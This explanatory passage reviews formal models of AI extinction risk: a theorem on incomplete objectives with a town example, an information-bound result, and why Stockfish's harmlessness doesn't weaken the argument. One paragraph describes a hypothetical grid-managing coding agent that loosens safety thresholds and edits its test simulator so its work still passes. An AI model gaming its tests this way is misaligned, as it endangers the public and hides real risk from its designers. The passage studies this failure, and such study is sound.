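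They are less hopeful about testing the argument as a whole. A rigorous proof would require experts to find near-optimal strategies in the model and show that they are near-optimal. Experts can do this for some variants of poker and for toy problems, but every condition on the list makes a model harder to solve. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, which is risky if the argument is right. The paper therefore suggests that extinction risk from AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

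### Models in which things can go very badly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell avoid some of this difficulty with a much simpler model. As in their content recommender, the robot's objective includes only some of the attributes a person wants more of, all the attributes draw on a shared budget, and each has a minimum value.

Their main theorem is that for any level of utility, however low, there is a floor low enough that the robot will eventually push the person's utility down to that level or below. This holds for every continuous objective that always rewards more of the attributes it includes, whichever algorithm the robot uses. The theorem requires that, for any level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact, which here means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level.

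Suppose a town cares about goods, *G*, and clean air, *A*, but its robot maximizes only goods. Both depend on the same workers, so *G* + *A* can't exceed zero, where zero is a reference point on each scale. The town's utility is 10 − 2^(−*G*) − 2^(−*A*), so each unit of clean air lost lowers utility twice as much as the one before.

| Goods | Clean air | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 5.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
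| 2 | −2 | 5.75 |
| 4 | −4 | −6.06 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,014 |

At first the robot helps, because the town starts with too few goods. If clean air can't fall below −2, the robot stops there, and the town ends up exactly as well off as it started. With the same robot and objective but a floor of −10, the town ends in catastrophe.

The shared budget matters as much as the floor. Suppose goods and clean air depend on different workers, with separate limits of 10 and 2. The robot can then raise goods to 10 without reducing clean air, and utility rises to about 9.75. Omitting clean air from the robot's objective is harmless here because goods and clean air don't compete for the same workers.

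Compactness rules out cases where people don't mind the trade. If the town's utility were *G* + *A*, the robot could reduce clean air to minus a million and produce a million extra goods, and the town would be no worse off despite the extreme air level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that can't affect the attributes its objective leaves out. If its objective values the remaining attributes the same way the person does, every gain for the robot is also a gain for the person. A sealed chess program resembles that robot, since its moves change nothing outside the board. So the theory that predicts disaster in the town also predicts that Stockfish will be harmless, however strong it gets.

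Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing a policy chosen with no information about the world or the designer's wishes with a very capable agent that has a random objective. The policy is useless but mild, while the agent is likely to be catastrophic because it will rearrange the world to suit preferences unrelated to anyone's. In chess, this difference almost disappears. A program that plays random moves will lose, and a brilliant program with a random preference among winning, drawing and losing may lose on purpose, but either loss has the same effect outside the game.

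Their higher-stakes example is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid. It earns reward for keeping outages low and for passing periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The designers could forbid this trick once they knew about it, but there are too many others to list in advance.

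Under their theorem, the designer must supply at least *D*/*a* bits of information. For each outcome, take the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The largest of these averages is *a*. *D* is larger when random objectives lead to worse results relative to the lowest acceptable value. If that value is 0.5 and random objectives achieve about 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *a* is one in a thousand, the designer needs at least 2,300 bits, which is less than a page of text. If *a* is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 290 gigabytes. A strong chess engine can win, draw or lose against a weak opponent almost at will, so *a* is close to 1, and its designer can specify the right outcome in one word.

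Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about the designer's wishes can produce an objective that does some good if the optimization is weak enough. An objective that works under moderate optimization could therefore still lead to disaster at full strength.

Both models assume that terrible outcomes are available and then show how an optimizer would reach them, so neither shows that the real world works this way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would also fail the condition about labels, because community well-being enters their content recommender as a ready-made number.

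### Why harmless games don't count against the argument

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the hypothesis that strong optimizers cause extreme outcomes whenever they can. Stockfish then wins a game, and the world outside the game is unchanged. The probability of this observation is essentially 1 whether or not the hypothesis is true, because the engine had no means of changing the outside world. The estimate should therefore stay at 50%, however many such games Stockfish wins.

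In an environment where disaster is possible, runs without one could count against the hypothesis. Suppose disaster would occur in 60% of runs if the hypothesis were true and in 2% if it were false. Ten runs without a disaster would have a probability of about 0.0001 if it were true and 0.82 if it were false. Seeing them would lower the probability that the hypothesis is true from an initial 50% to about 0.01%.

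For the same reason, Stockfish's wins don't support the hypothesis. They show that a machine can be much better than people at reaching a goal, which both sides already accept. If Alice launched her rocket a thousand times in a model where the Moon never moves, it would land every time, but Bob would still have good reason to expect the real rocket to miss.
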